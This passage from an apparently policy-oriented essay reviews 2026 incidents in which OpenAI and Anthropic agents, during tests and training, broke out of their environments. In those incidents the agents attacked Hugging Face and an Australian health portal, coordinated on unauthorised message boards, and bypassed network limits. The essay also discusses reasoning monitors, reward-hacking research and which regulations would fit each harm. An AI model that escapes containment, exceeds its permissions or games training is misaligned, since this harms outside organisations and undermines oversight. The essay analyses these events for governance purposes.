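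OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these evaluations. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software using lessons from the incident. OpenAI also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this kind of test when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

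Two METR staff members and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Like OpenAI's account, their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

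After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, involving three models, that breached three organisations. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. Checking the connection before the test would therefore have been the easiest way to prevent the breaches. Anthropic adds that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. The two organisations it reached hadn't noticed the intrusions, so a regulator that relied on victims' reports would not have learned of them.

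The activity that led to the Medicare incident is less clear. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says the agent was researching public medical spending, and OpenAI says its models were trying to look up answers. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* refers to both a training exercise and an evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, describes an internal agent without the safeguards of public models. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If a law covered only training, the company and the regulator could argue for months about whether it covered this case.

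OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The company notified the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the event, by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the message the next day.

The September incident happened in a training run. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent working on a search task got round OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert, which a person acknowledged. The run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. The incident happened even though, according to OpenAI, the scoring in this run already penalised such behaviour correctly.

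In August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that, after it deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access for its tests, the model took unauthorised actions online. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that the company's tests before deployment had missed and that appeared during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. In September *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also exchanged messages on a German wiki, and that the company had kept quiet about it for weeks.

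### What the companies paused

Both companies stopped some of their work in response. Most details in the table come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Business Standard reported OpenAI's September pause.

| Company | Activity paused | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Until staff had cleared each type of work |
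| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August |
| OpenAI, September | All other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until it had confirmed a fix and tested its systems again |
| Anthropic, from 23 July | All cyber evaluations at first, including external ones on unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August |
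| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some |

OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved in the September incident. Neither company announced a cap on its total compute. Most of the pauses depended on what a model could access or how well staff had checked its tasks. The companies could apply them because they know what each job is for. A regulator would need the developer's logs to do the same.

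Stopping evaluations also creates a safety risk, because companies use them to find out what a new model can do before release. OpenAI reduced this risk by moving safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first. Anthropic resumed external testing after its partners agreed to practices such as blocking internet access by default, confirming that each task has a solution and monitoring runs in real time.

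The companies' longer-term remedy is to monitor more of their agents. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though the figure varies a lot. That is a large addition, but going without the model would be a far greater loss. After the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The September run lasted much longer than 30 minutes, amid confusion about whether someone should have stopped it.

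### Which rules could have reached the incidents

The compute thresholds in force at the time might have identified OpenAI and Anthropic as companies to watch, but they wouldn't have stopped any of the incidents. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to report certain safety incidents, and most of the types it lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The remaining type is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify, but Anthropic's breaches probably wouldn't, because the models used a connection that someone had left open.

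The EU's reporting requirement for serious incidents may not have covered the main model behind the July attack, because OpenAI never planned to put it on the market. The Commission couldn't yet fine model providers when three of the four main incidents happened, and New York's law wasn't yet in force for any of them.

Stricter proposals would have helped only if they were drastic. A training ceiling would have had to rule out models on the scale of GPT-5.6 Sol. A limit on chips would have had to be tiny. Suppose a thousand agents ran on the example model with 200 billion active parameters, each writing 50 tokens a second. They would need about 100 H100s, and from 8 to 19 July they would have performed

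100 × (2 × 10¹⁴) × 950,400 ≈ 1.9 × 10²² FLOP,

about a thousandth of what it took to train the model. Real agents also read a great deal, but even ten times this amount would be easy to miss in a company with more than a million chips.

A cap on development compute might even have protected the evaluations. The AI Futures Project's version reserves a share of compute for safety research, and testing for dangerous abilities is a standard part of that research. Rules on customer accounts wouldn't have applied, because no customer was involved.

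Duties on the company as a whole come closest, because they can cover tests, training and internal use together. They would also avoid the dispute over which activity led to the Medicare incident. The official response to the July attack also focused on the company's conduct. A multistate letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated, a failure that would have mattered whatever the model's FLOP count.

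### Training as the root cause

Supporters of limits on training can reply that security failures in a test lead to these incidents only when the model can break into other companies' systems, and that training gives it that ability. Relying on containment requires every developer, contractor and government tester to get it right every time. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, and some of their users won't try to contain them at all.

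Training may also have made the models more willing to misbehave. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the training environment became more common during a run that contributed to its research model, and that training then reinforced them. To test a similar explanation, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real reinforcement learning environments (tasks with a scoring procedure) in which earlier models had cheated or could have. In simulations based partly on the 2026 incidents, the new model tended to break out of its test environment and attack simulated companies. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's released models.

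This is good evidence that training matters, but it supports rules on the content of training more than rules on its size. Training on 80 flawed environments could take as many FLOP as training on 80 sound ones. Anthropic had already found less burdensome ways to intervene. In February it discarded three days of a training run after seeing signs of cheating. In April it froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of those in use. It admits that some flawed environments still got through, and it doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause.

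METR wants independent investigators to examine each serious incident. According to The Decoder, they would ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Until such investigations take place, most evidence on causes will come from the companies.

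The root-cause argument therefore justifies close monitoring of training, including inspection of the tasks that models learn from. It would also justify a ceiling on training if a capability were too dangerous to exist anywhere, or if containment kept failing. Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, which strengthens the case for a ceiling. But the argument doesn't show that a ceiling would have been the least burdensome way to prevent the incidents of 2026. A ceiling also wouldn't protect against models that companies have already trained, which still need secure tests and supervision.

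### Electricity, water and construction

People who live near a data centre have little reason to care whether its chips are training a model or serving customers. Nearly all the electricity that the chips use becomes heat either way. If a 100-megawatt site removed all its heat by evaporating water, which takes about 2.4 million joules per litre, it would lose

10⁸ ÷ (2.4 × 10⁶) × 86,400 ≈ 3.6 million litres a day.

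Many sites evaporate less water because they use closed cooling loops or outside air, though these sometimes use more electricity. A site's cooling system and location affect local water supplies far more than whether it runs training or inference.

Sudden swings in electricity demand are an exception, since they come mainly from large training runs. But a grid operator could require the data centre to install batteries or change its load more gradually, which could let the company carry out the same run without disturbing the grid.

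The split of data-centre electricity between training and inference must be inferred mostly from how companies use their compute. Inference took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, while serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. These shares are only a rough guide to electricity use, because busy chips draw more power than idle ones and research includes a lot of inference. Google's figure of 60% for inference measures energy, but its data end in 2021.

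The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption and give the information to the AI Office on request. On the form in the EU's voluntary code of practice, providers enter the energy used for training. For inference, they enter only the amount of computation a sample task takes, which isn't enough to work out how much energy the service uses in a year.

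Counting only the energy used to train a model can leave out the much larger amount used to serve it. Epoch AI's figures for Google's Omaha site imply about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, training the example model on 15 trillion tokens at 40% utilisation would use about 15 gigawatt-hours. Serving a trillion tokens a day at 20% utilisation would use about 0.67 gigawatt-hours a day, or nearly 250 gigawatt-hours a year. The training figure would also leave out the energy used in experiments to develop the model.

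Measuring the whole site avoids these gaps. A 2024 EU regulation requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their yearly energy and water use, whatever they compute. These reports would be a poor way to detect a dangerous model, but they cover every activity that affects the neighbours.

For the same reason, a construction ban such as the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium suits local harms better than model risks. A new site's demand for power and water depends largely on its size, location and cooling, all of which officials can examine before they grant a permit. If a company builds somewhere else instead, the ban has still protected the local residents. Moving the building doesn't reduce model risks, because a model trained in another state can attack the same computers. A ban on new buildings also wouldn't have stopped the attack on Hugging Face,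 which OpenAI's agents carried out from chips the company was already using.

Even some environmental harms extend too far for a local ban to prevent. A data centre in the next county may raise electricity prices across the region if both counties share a grid, and its carbon emissions affect the climate equally wherever it is. A regional grid authority or a national carbon price would deal with these harms better than a county planning office.

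### Job losses and misuse by customers

AI causes job losses when employers use it in place of workers, so the losses come mostly from inference. Training makes this possible, but the model an employer uses may be too small for any compute threshold to cover. Payroll and employment data are much better evidence of job losses than training records, which don't show which jobs a model will affect, or a provider's token totals, which don't show whether a customer has cut staff or produced more.

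A cap on inference would also have to be very tight to protect many jobs. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second on the example model uses about a tenth of an H100. That share costs 18 cents an hour at Heim and Koessler's rental price. If a cap raised the price of compute tenfold, the agent's writing would cost $1.80 an hour, still far below most wages in rich countries. Agents that read long documents or use larger models cost more, but such a high price would also keep AI out of hospitals and schools.

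Governments can respond to job losses with unemployment benefits, retraining and taxes, none of which requires them to monitor chips. Unless the losses come very suddenly, governments also have more time to act than a company does when its agents are attacking someone. A cap on development compute could make job losses worse, since it would probably free chips for serving customers.

Misuse by customers also happens during inference, but the provider may have useful evidence of it. PC Gamer describes a group of ChatGPT users who wrote in simplified Chinese and requested political cartoons about subjects such as the electricity costs of AI data centres. Networks of fake accounts then posted the cartoons on social media. OpenAI linked the users to China's public security system partly through terms in their prompts. The operation achieved very little, and metering compute would not have revealed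 it.

OpenAI would have had none of this evidence if the users had run a downloaded model on their own computers. The last easy chance to prevent that kind of misuse is when a developer decides whether to publish a model's parameters. That decision uses almost no compute, so a regulator that monitored only training runs, chips and tokens would miss it.

### Matching harms to targets

The table shows where each harm happens and where a government or company could best observe and limit it. For agents that escape during tests, the table assumes containment can be made to work. If it can't, the best place to limit the harm is earlier, in the training run.

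| Harm | Activity during which it happens | Best point to observe | Best point to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents attack outside systems | Evaluation, reinforcement learning or internal use | Live monitoring by the developer, with prompt incident reports | Network access, tools and permission to continue the run |
| Models learn to cheat | Reinforcement learning | Training tasks and logs | Flawed tasks, before or during the run |
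| AI research accelerates beyond human control | Experiments and internal deployment | Development compute and records of what agents do | Development compute, or the models allowed to do research |
| A capability too dangerous for anyone to have | Any use, including use of stolen copies | Plans for large training runs, and tests during them | Training runs, backed by controls on chips |
| Misuse through a company's service | Inference for customers | Requests and account records | The user's access |
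| Misuse of a downloaded model | Inference on private hardware | Tests before release | Publication of the parameters |
| Job losses | Mostly inference for employers | Payroll and employment data | Labour and tax policy |
| Local pressure on electricity and water | Every use of the site | Meters at the site | Building permits and grid connections |
| Sudden swings in grid demand | Mainly large training runs | Power readings at the site | Technical conditions for grid connection |
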